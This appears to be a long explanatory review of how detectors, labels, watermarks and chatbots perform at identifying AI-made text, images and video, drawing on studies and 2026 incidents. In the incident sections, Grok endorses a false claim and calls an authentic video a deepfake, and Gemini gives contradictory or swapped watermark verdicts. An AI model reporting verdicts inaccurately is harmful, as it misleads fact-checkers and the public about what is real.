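In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, whose wording was especially predictable.

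The researchers then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays richer vocabulary, and the false-positive rate fell to 12%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their false-positive rate from 5% to 57%. Changing the vocabulary alone therefore affected the detectors' results. The detectors were more likely to classify the Chinese students' essays as human-written after ChatGPT had edited them.

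Later tests suggest that the problem has shrunk but not gone away:

- Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by English learners, both before and after someone had corrected the grammar.
- Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).
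- Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on Liang and colleagues' essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, and its scores had almost no relation to predictability, so something else must explain the gap.
- In Czech, the same tool flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% by native children, a difference that could be due to chance. Learners of Czech made many grammatical errors, which made their writing less predictable.
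- Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four free detectors. The best on school essays, Desklib, recognized 77% of those by English learners as human, compared with 85% of the others. It did far worse on short, informal writing, recognizing 20% of texts in African American English and 35% in standard American English.

Comparing groups of writers cannot separate the effect of language from those of topic or age. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100%. The same human edits raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered the MAGE classifier's from 17% to 8%. The study shows that detectors can be sensitive to style, but it included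 no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot measure a gap between native and non-native writers.

Anyone choosing a detector should therefore look up its false-positive rate for the people whose writing it will check. Epoch AI's test found near-zero rates on text by well-known writers, which is little evidence about the rates for language learners. Garland's argument also applies, because the average rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

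### Readers who know the style

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge 300 nonfiction articles and explain each decision. Five of them often used chatbots for writing, and eSchool News (2025) adds that they were skilled in analyzing language, as teachers, writers or editors are. Without training or feedback, these five misjudged only one article by majority vote. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound human, but the five still did better than most of the detectors.

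A vote among five people who were each right about 93% of the time would achieve this result if their mistakes were independent, so a single expert is probably less accurate than the group. The readers relied heavily on particular words and phrases, but they also noticed subtler features that detectors have trouble assessing.

The result suggests that long exposure to chatbot text may train people better than a short list of signs. In Geissler and colleagues' trials, ten practice images taught people almost nothing. A frequent chatbot user, by contrast, has read hundreds of answers, knowing each time that a machine wrote them. Regular use might also keep the skill up to date as models change. But Russell and colleagues did not assign anyone to use chatbots, and people who write and edit for a living may read more closely. A trial that gave ordinary readers a few weeks of labeled examples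 could show whether exposure itself improves detection.

### What a correct verdict is worth

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text helps against misinformation only if such text is more often false than human-written text, as it was in one large study. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a Pangram scan of 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers, which flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI.

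Suppose 5% of the unflagged articles contain an invented claim, which would mean that 41% of the flagged ones do. A flag then raises the chance that an article contains one from about 8% to 41%, which helps an editor decide what to check. But 59% of the flagged articles would contain no invented claim, and 55% of the articles with invented claims would not be flagged.

A flag also becomes less useful as AI writing becomes normal. If half of all articles were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, 23% of all articles would contain an invented claim, compared with only 41% of flagged articles. Flags would become even less useful if models invented fewer claims. Opinion pieces in three leading newspapers were already 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain AI text, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures. A flag on a politician's column shows that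 the politician had help writing it, which has little bearing on its accuracy.

Fact-checkers often reach a verdict without determining who or what made an item. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* examined 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact about items that might have involved AI. Full Fact was certain of AI's involvement in 33 and almost certain in another 13. In the other 66, it used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood.

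Text detectors may be more useful for judging whole websites because a site, like a bot account with many posts, gives a detector plenty of text from one source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites NewsGuard's count of 2,089 undisclosed AI-generated news sites. Detecting that chatbots write a whole site can also help a lateral reader judge it, because a supposed local newspaper whose every article comes from a chatbot probably has no reporters to witness the events it describes.

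## Experiments that combine people, detectors and outside evidence

An editor with a suspicious video can look at it closely, run a detector or search for independent reports. In several experiments, combining methods gave worse results than using the best one alone.

### What a combination needs

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. For this to happen, they must make mistakes on different items, and somebody must be able to tell which of them is right when they disagree.

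Suppose an editor judges 70 of 100 videos correctly, a detector judges 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both will be right about 56 videos and wrong about 6, and they will disagree about the other 38. An editor who always knew which verdict to trust would get 94 videos right. One who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would get about 75, fewer than the detector alone. To do better than the detector, the editor has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly.

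People and detectors often make different mistakes, as they did on the DF26 clips. In *Is this real?*, the algorithm did better than people on still images, and people did better on videos. It is much harder to know which to trust on a particular item.

### Software that searches for evidence

Software can also combine the two defenses. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues compared three ways of judging a picture and its caption: five image detectors, a system that searches for outside evidence, and the same system with a detector's verdict added.

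A language model that can interpret pictures chooses tools, such as web search and checks of names and dates, and collects evidence about the caption and the picture separately. Two AI agents then debate the evidence, one against the claim and the other for it, and a third model reads the debate and gives the verdict.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

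F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The platform detector in the earlier example had a recall of 90% and classified about 95% of all images correctly, but its F1 would be only 0.41 because just 27% of its flags were right. The paper's figures appear to average the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false claims. A program that gives every item the same answer cannot score above 0.5 on that measure.

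The researchers used two test collections, MMFakeBench and DGM4. Most of the false items in MMFakeBench have a misleading caption or a reused picture. DGM4 includes pictures with swapped or edited faces.

| System | MMFakeBench: accuracy | MMFakeBench: F1 | DGM4: accuracy | DGM4: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image detectors | 26–79% | 0.25–0.53 | 45–51% | 0.33–0.49 |
| Evidence search with a detector | 76% | 0.74 | 51% | 0.51 |
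| Evidence search alone | 82% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.55 |

Averaged over true and false claims, every detector's recall on both collections was between 49% and 53%, while guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is inflated on MMFakeBench because one answer is much more common than the other. The most accurate detector there was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the evidence search, but its F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the evidence search.

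The test scored the detectors on whether the claim was true, a task they were not built for. A detector that correctly found no manipulation in a genuine photograph was marked wrong if the caption was false. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well these detectors recognize altered pictures, but it does show what happens when a newsroom treats "no manipulation found" as "true".

Adding a detector's verdict lowered the search system's F1 by 0.07 on MMFakeBench and 0.04 on DGM4. In one failed case, someone had swapped a face in a picture so smoothly that the lighting and background still looked natural:

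1. The detector rated the picture real with high confidence.
2. Because of that rating, the system stopped examining the picture early.
3. Its searches turned up accurate evidence for the text.
4. Both debating agents cited the detector's verdict alongside that evidence.
5. The judge ruled the item real.

Here the detector gave the wrong verdict, which also cut short the checks that might have exposed the swap. A "real" verdict means only that the detector found none of the traces it can recognize. One remedy would be to investigate further after a "fake" verdict and ignore a "real" one, but the experiment did not test this.

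Searching for evidence was not always reliable either. On DGM4, the search system's average recall was only 61%. A search can confirm that an event took place but miss that someone changed one face in the photograph of it.

### People who see a detector's verdict

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on advice from a deepfake detector. In the main sample, 304 paid participants watched ten-second clips of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, and stated how sure they were that each clip was real or fake. They then saw a detector's estimate of how likely the clip was to be fake and could revise their answer. The detector had won a competition with 2,116 entrants.

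On 50 clips from the competition, participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73% after they saw the detector's estimate. The detector alone classified about 80% of these clips correctly, so the typical participant would have done better by copying the detector. Participants couldn't have known that, because the detector was only 65% accurate on the competition's full test of 4,000 clips.

The overall gain combines a benefit from correct advice with harm from bad advice:

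| Clips | Effect of seeing the detector's estimate |
|---|---|
| 40 clips that the detector judged correctly | Accuracy rose by 10.4 points on average |
| 10 clips on which it was wrong or undecided | Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average |
| Deepfake of Kim Jong-un, rated 2% likely to be fake | Correct answers fell from 56% to 34% |
| Deepfake of Vladimir Putin, rated 8% likely to be fake | Correct answers fell from 70% to 55% |

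The harm on the ten clips looks small partly because some of the detector's estimates there were close to 50%, which gives people little reason to change their minds. The detector was confidently wrong about the two political deepfakes, which the researchers analyzed separately. Groh and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognize swapped faces and failed on altered lip movements. Participants could consider whether Kim would speak English or say such a thing, yet many gave up a correct answer after seeing the detector's estimate.

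If every wrong estimate did as much harm as those two, about 18.5 points, a detector would have to be right on more than roughly 64% of clips to help people. Many detectors are less accurate than that on clips from new generators, and they also tend to make confident mistakes on them. The original 7-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much an outdated detector would help people today.

Averaging many people's answers for each clip gave better results than relying on individuals. When people answered after seeing the detector's estimate, their averaged answers were better than both the unaided averages and the detector. This could help a platform that can ask dozens of reviewers about one clip, but not a reader judging it alone.

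The more recent *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains why individuals gain so little. It combines ten datasets of human decisions made with and without AI advice, totaling more than 41,000 decisions. One dataset came from the deepfake experiment, another concerned news headlines, and the rest covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and classifying book reviews.

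When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. Converted in the same way as the earlier results, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 62%.

Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI each judge the item without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is the verdict. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The table uses Berger and colleagues' averages for 100 typical cases, of which about 34 produce a disagreement.

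| How the disagreement ends | Right answers when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's answer and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person decides independently | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

The second person rejects fewer of the AI's mistakes, because unaided people tend to be wrong about the same items as the AI. The method still does better than advice because the AI is right more often than not when it disagrees. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points across all ten collections and was about 4.5 points overall.

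The method takes more labor, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. It also depends on people having some skill at the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time. Many people do no better on the most convincing synthetic videos, so a second person would add little there. A second person who looked for independent reports of the event might add more, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

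Other experiments found that people rely too heavily on AI advice. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, and their performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. The paper cites preliminary evidence that people resist bad advice better if they first decide for themselves. That might help explain why wrong advice did less damage in the deepfake experiment, where everyone had to answer before seeing the detector's estimate.

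Evidence on today's detectors is thin. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) studied people who repeatedly saw deepfakes with sound and got feedback on their answers, but it did not test advice from a detector. It concludes that controlled experiments are still needed to establish whether detector outputs, displays of uncertainty or explanations help people.

### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

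Results have been discouraging so far in experiments that give people the reasons for advice to help them tell good advice from bad.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made a decision alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation of it. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. The study's statistics imply only 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People who started out more confident were less likely to accept a prediction that contradicted them. This helps only if their confidence is justified, and Bray and colleagues found that people judging synthetic faces were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

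*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none in an experiment on about 200 people. The kind of explanation made no difference to people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged 5.8 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was wrong, so they hardly noticed its mistakes. The AI's stated certainty had a larger effect, as people's confidence averaged 5.9 when it was high and 5.6 when it was low.

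A confidence score can help if it matches how often the detector is right. When a detector that reports 95% confidence is right 95% of the time, readers can rely on it in those cases and use their own judgment when it reports 55%. Groh and colleagues showed their participants a confidence score, but the detector was confident and wrong about the two political deepfakes. A detector's score reflects how closely an item resembles its training examples, so the detector may report high confidence about a kind of fake that was not in its training data. People using a detector on new material therefore also need to know how often it has been right about similar material.

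In the work of Berger and colleagues, expert dermatologists were also no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Across 16 comparisons, independent judgments beat explained advice 11 times, tied twice and lost three times.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes has a limited effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned people reported noticing mistakes, compared with 81.6% of people without the warning. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4% and 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also easier to notice that a tool makes mistakes than to tell which of its verdicts are wrong.

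### Conversations with an AI system

Besides giving a verdict, a chatbot can present evidence, answer objections and respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 22% this way. According to a follow-up analysis, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked whether such conversations also teach people to judge new items. They followed 67 American and British adults for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. The items were news pictures with captions, some real and some AI-made. Each session had three parts:

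1. People rated four items as real or fake on their own.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer. They then rated the items again.
3. They rated new items without help.

Talking with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%.

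The benefit did not carry over to new items. By the fourth week, people's accuracy on the new items they judged after the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot and had stopped scrutinizing suspicious items themselves. Eighteen of the 67 had grown more confident in what the chatbot was teaching them.

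The evidence that the chatbot made people worse at judging news is weaker than it appears from the headline figure. The study had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so harder items, boredom or tiredness could have caused the decline. Ratings made before each session's conversation are a better measure of lasting skill. They fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. The safest conclusion is that a month of conversations built no measurable skill, and that people may do worse right after losing the chatbot's help.

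The gain of 21 points is also too optimistic for everyday use. The researchers began with 55 items and dropped the six that their system had misclassified, so participants never talked with a chatbot that was wrong. Based on the published rates, if the chatbot had discussed those six items too and been as persuasive when wrong as when right, people's accuracy would have been about 73% before the conversations and 85% after, a gain of about 13 points. Chatbots do give wrong verdicts in public use, and the study's items were older and probably easier than breaking news.

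A pilot test in the same paper, on a tiny sample, suggests that software can combine evidence and image inspection well. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o classified every item correctly when given both the picture and web results for the headline. It got 79% right with web results alone and 43% with the picture alone, partly because it often declined to answer. The contrast with Sagar and colleagues' result makes sense because GPT-4o weighed the picture itself against the reports, while their system received a detector's verdict and could not assess how reliable it was.

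The chatbot's way of talking may also matter. When it asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This resembles ordinary teaching, in which working out an answer is harder than hearing it. But the researchers examined many conversational tactics and did not assign them at random, so the pattern may be due to chance or to differences between participants.

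A conversation can have a lasting effect on the specific belief it addresses. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a conversation about a common misconception with a textbook passage and a neutral chat. After ten days, people who had discussed the misconception believed it least. After two months, they still believed it about 20 points less than the neutral-chat group, but their advantage over the textbook readers had shrunk to 8 points and could have been due to chance. A well-written explanation may therefore achieve much of the same effect, and it is easier to check in advance than a conversation that is different each time.

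These results suggest that a chatbot with good evidence can correct a false belief, often for weeks. They also suggest that the reader needs either the chatbot again or separate training, such as the lessons in lateral reading, to judge the next false claim.

### What labels do to belief

Readers on a social media platform usually see a label such as "AI-generated" rather than a detector's score. The platform may have based that label on a detector, a watermark, a provenance record or the creator's own statement.

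Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false headlines, some written by journalists or hoaxers and some rewritten by ChatGPT. They rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them.

The AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether a person or a machine had written the headline. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label did not improve discernment. The "false" label, which the researchers attached only to false headlines, lowered ratings by 9.33 points and increased discernment.

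The second experiment tested why the label lowers trust. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. Others read that AI had produced a first draft from a journalist's sources. With either explanation, the label had no significant effect. When participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered trust about as much as it did with no explanation. Without an explanation, people apparently assume that AI did all the work.

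Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found a similar effect in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a random sample of 3,861 people in Britain. This sample represents the public better than the paid online volunteers in most of these trials. All participants read an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC page, and for half of them it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. Similarly, the warning tested by Spearing and colleagues lowered trust in AI without changing what readers believed about taxes.

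Both experiments used text. Images may work differently, according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed each claim. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-made or camera-made pictures, in all four combinations. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on every AI-made picture, and one saw labels with some errors. The table compares each labeled group with the unlabeled group.

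| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera-made picture** | No detectable change | People believed it more often |
| **AI-made picture** | People believed it less often | People believed it less often |

Labels helped with only one of the four combinations, false claims with AI-made pictures, where people recognized 84.9% of the claims as false with a label and 82.1% without one. Labels also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI-made pictures and to accept false claims with genuine photographs. Average d′ for telling true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from about 63% to 61%. The difference was barely statistically significant.

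The pattern suggests that people used the label as a verdict on the claim. They took its presence to mean the claim was false and its absence to mean it was probably fine, which made recycled photographs more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues compare this to the implied truth effect, in which readers assume that a platform has checked anything it leaves without a warning. Altay and Gilardi looked for such an effect on headlines without labels and found none, so it may be stronger for pictures, or too small for their experiments to detect.

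Earlier research could not reveal this problem. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels lowered belief in AI-made images, but every image in their experiment was misleading. Labels look effective in such a test for the same reason that the *Bad News* game did in tests made up mostly of false headlines.

People who saw some labeling mistakes still relied on the labels, and believed AI-made pictures more when the label was missing. Someone who strips a watermark or uses a generator that doesn't add one would therefore gain some credibility on a platform that labels all other AI-made pictures. People also could not tell how reliable the labels were. Of those who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI-made pictures.

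Even so, 76% wanted such labels on real platforms. Creators may be less keen, because some studies cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that labeled posts get less engagement. If so, honest creators lose engagement by disclosing their use of AI, while deceivers who don't disclose it avoid that loss and may benefit from the missing label.

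## Audits and incidents in public use

In an experiment, researchers choose the items, the tool and when people see a verdict. In public use, anyone can upload any copy of a file to any detector and post whichever answer suits them, often before a reporter has looked into the event. Audits and news reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many such cases, but they can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate because checks that go well rarely make the news.

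### Five detectors and pictures of a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and suspect pictures of the war soon filled social media. In late April and early May, the rating company NewsGuard tested five popular detection tools on such pictures. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, describe the audit. They took 15 authentic images from publishers such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two altered copies of each:

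- The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background.
- The heavy edit changed what the picture seemed to prove, for example by adding a missile that hits a ship or by changing the flag on a plane.

The auditors ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". The table gives the results for four of the tools.

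| Tool | Authentic images flagged (of 15) | Lightly edited images flagged (of 15) | Heavily edited images flagged (of 15) | Share of the tool's flags that fell on heavily edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 | 38% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 | 48% |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 | 52% |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 | 56% |

The fifth tool, Hive, flagged none of the authentic images and 4 of the lightly edited ones. Across all five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts on authentic images (13.33%) were wrong. ScamAI's error rate on authentic images was 40%.

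Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools with confidence. A tool that wrongly flags one photograph in ten would still correctly clear all 15 about a fifth of the time, so the clean records of Hive and Sightengine don't show that their false alarms are rare. ScamAI's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. War photographs may also be unusually hard for detectors. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, odd lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these.

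The disagreement between the tools is a more reliable finding. They did not all agree on 35 of the 45 images, and someone who wants to deny that a photograph is real needs only one tool to flag it. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 authentic images, and the five tools together raised ten false alarms, so between 6 and 10 of the authentic images (40% to 67%) were flagged by at least one tool.

The tools also used different definitions of "AI-generated". ScamAI's co-founder said that its model classifies any real image with an AI filter as manipulated, while Sightengine's founder said that its base model is meant to detect images that AI made or heavily edited. Both definitions are defensible for judging an image's origin, but readers usually want to know whether a picture is misleading. Only the heavily edited images, a third of the total, were misleading. They accounted for 12 of ScamAI's 32 flags,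 hardly better than picking images at random.

Source checking would probably have worked well on this set. Every heavily edited picture had a published original. A reverse image search should find it within a minute or two, and comparing the two would reveal the added missile or the changed flag. The search would find no original for a scene that a generator had invented.

### The café video and the liar's dividend

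On March 12, 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press conference by video link while rumors spread that an Iranian strike had killed him. In a blurry still, part of his palm looked like a sixth finger. X users concluded that the video had been made with AI to hide his death, and one such post got nearly five million views. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

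On March 15, Netanyahu posted a video in which he orders coffee at a café near Jerusalem and holds up both hands. Someone ran it through the detection tool Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and users hostile to Israel shared the score as proof of his death. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?*, an AFP article, that other tools gave the opposite result.

Reuters verified the video the same day by confirming where and when it was filmed. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) reports that the interior matched file imagery of the café and that the café had posted several videos and photographs of the visit that Sunday. Two days later, Tuquero matched the beams and shelves to a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. That older video is good evidence about the room because nobody could have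 made it to support the story. A generator might still imitate a real room, so the café's own pictures of the visit matter too.

Forensic analysis took longer and was less decisive. The human rights organization WITNESS passed the video to three independent expert teams. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), published on March 20 by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reported their results. All three teams found no significant evidence of manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Tuquero consulted two researchers at Northwestern University, who got mixed results from their own analysis.

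The video's blurred background probably caused Hive's error. NewsGuard suspects a filter or a light edit, while the WITNESS experts suggest a phone's portrait mode. In the later audit, Hive passed every untouched photograph but flagged about a quarter of those that NewsGuard had lightly edited and blurred, which fits this explanation. A tool that raises few false alarms on ordinary pictures can still raise one, with a high score, on an important picture.

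The correct answer was available within hours, but the rumor continued. Grok, the chatbot built into X, had already endorsed the claim of a sixth finger, and it then called the café video a deepfake. On March 16, Netanyahu posted another video, filmed outdoors. A Community Note, a correction that X's users write and vote on, labeled that video fake because a ring seemed to vanish in some frames. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates war footage, told BOOM that when their evidence was disproved, people moved straight on to the next supposed flaw.

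The skeptics inspected the video for artifacts, much as the lessons on synthetic images advise. They counted fingers, watched whether the coffee moved and looked for objects that disappeared. But generators had mostly stopped making extra fingers by then, and compression produces many of the other oddities. Someone who learns a list of flaws without seeing plenty of compressed real video can therefore reject authentic footage.

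Denials of this kind were common during the war:

- Chopra reports that users falsely accused the *New York Times* of publishing an AI-made photograph of a crowd in Tehran, and that others circulated fake heatmaps and satellite images to discredit real evidence.
- President Trump wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the pictures. Some war clips were indeed fake, which makes so broad a denial hard to refute.
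- An official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack after a deadly strike on a school in Minab. AFP judged the picture very likely AI-made, although the strike was real. A search for reports would have confirmed the strike but not the picture, and an exposed fake of a real event gives deniers a reason to doubt the event.

WITNESS says that human rights groups now have their footage authenticated before anyone disputes it, because they expect opponents to call it AI-made. This burdens honest witnesses even when nobody believes that claim.

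These cases show that people use the argument, but counting posts does not measure how many people it persuades. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured persuasion in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real political scandals and hypothetical replies from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but did little when there was video. They ran these experiments before AI video became convincing, so video may now be less effective against such false claims.

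### What watermarks settled and what they confused

A watermark check should avoid the problem with Hive's score, because the matching tool looks for a signal that a generator added on purpose. Google's SynthID had a clear success in July 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell had seldom appeared in public since entering hospital on June 14, and a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture on July 8. The watermark had survived screenshots on both platforms, according to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

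This picture would have been hard to expose by checking sources. A search would have confirmed that McConnell had been in hospital, which made the fake more believable, and few people knew what the room looked like. A careful reader might have noticed that no news outlet had published the picture or named a photographer, but that is weaker evidence than a watermark. Checking for the watermark takes a single upload, so it could have exposed the fake within minutes of the picture's first appearance.

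The same case shows that results depend on which checker is used. OpenAI had begun adding SynthID marks to its images in May 2026, but its checker and Google's did not yet read each other's marks. In eWeek's small test, Google's checker recognized a cropped picture from Google's own generator but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker recognized an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it, as well as pictures from Gemini. Finding no watermark with only one checker was therefore weak evidence that a picture was not AI-made.

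Six months earlier, the record was much worse. On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. At the time, Google told the public to check for SynthID by uploading an image to its chatbot, as Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts by its journalists to do so:

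1. Gemini reported that the White House picture, and a cropped copy of it, contained signs of Google's AI tools. It judged Noem's version to be the original. The Intercept published a story on this basis.
2. A few hours later, after Google said that it could not reproduce the result, Gemini called the White House picture authentic and did not mention SynthID at all.
3. Within another hour, Gemini said that it had used SynthID and that Google's AI had not made the picture.

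Google never explained the discrepancy. Either the first answer reported a watermark that wasn't there, or the third missed one that was, and The Intercept had no other tool to find out which. Establishing that the picture had been altered was much easier. Noem's photograph was public before the altered version appeared, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she had not been crying. Comparing the two pictures takes seconds, and although it doesn't reveal which software made the change, few readers need to know that.

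Another fault came to light in July 2026, after Maarten Schenk, co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, noticed that Gemini gave different verdicts on the same video in different chats. *Warning* describes his test with files of known origin: an AI-made picture of a robot, a phone photograph of a person, and a short video of each. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded an authentic file and an AI-made one, varying the order, and asked about each in turn. Gemini always gave the second file the same verdict as the first, which produced two false alarms and two misses.

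Schenk suspected that the chatbot mixed up the results after the watermark tool had returned them. If so, the watermark was not at fault. The mathematics of a watermark can guarantee that the matching tool raises few false alarms, but not that a chatbot reports the results correctly. Testing the tool on files of known origin exposed the problem, and starting a new chat for each file avoided it. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's own tests supported this.

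On October 7, Google opened a separate checking website to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It had previously tested such a site with journalists and media professionals. The site accepts images and videos and recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*), which partly solves the problem that eWeek found in July. Novak used Google's AI to make a picture of the politicians Donald Trump and Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's response described Grimace as an addition to a real photograph of the two politicians, although the entire picture was fake. A watermark can show that Google's AI made or edited an image, but that alone does not show whether the rest of the picture is real.

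Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the new detector had classified five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. If this was a mistake, it is harder to blame on a chatbot, because the detector is a standalone tool. The evidence that the images were authentic is mainly the posters' word, and a staff member could have retouched a picture with an AI feature without mentioning it. The camera's original file, or other people's photographs of the same event, could settle such a case quickly.

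Google changed the detector after the investigation, and Full Fact notes that it now answers "Unsure" about these images. That answer harms an honest politician less than a false accusation would, but it does not clear the politician, and opponents can still quote it. If the detector also answers "Unsure" about fakes with faint watermarks, it becomes less useful for identifying them.

### Chatbots and search summaries as fact-checkers

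Many people now ask a chatbot whether a claim is true, which leaves the source checking to software. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how well this works. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. They asked it again after publication.

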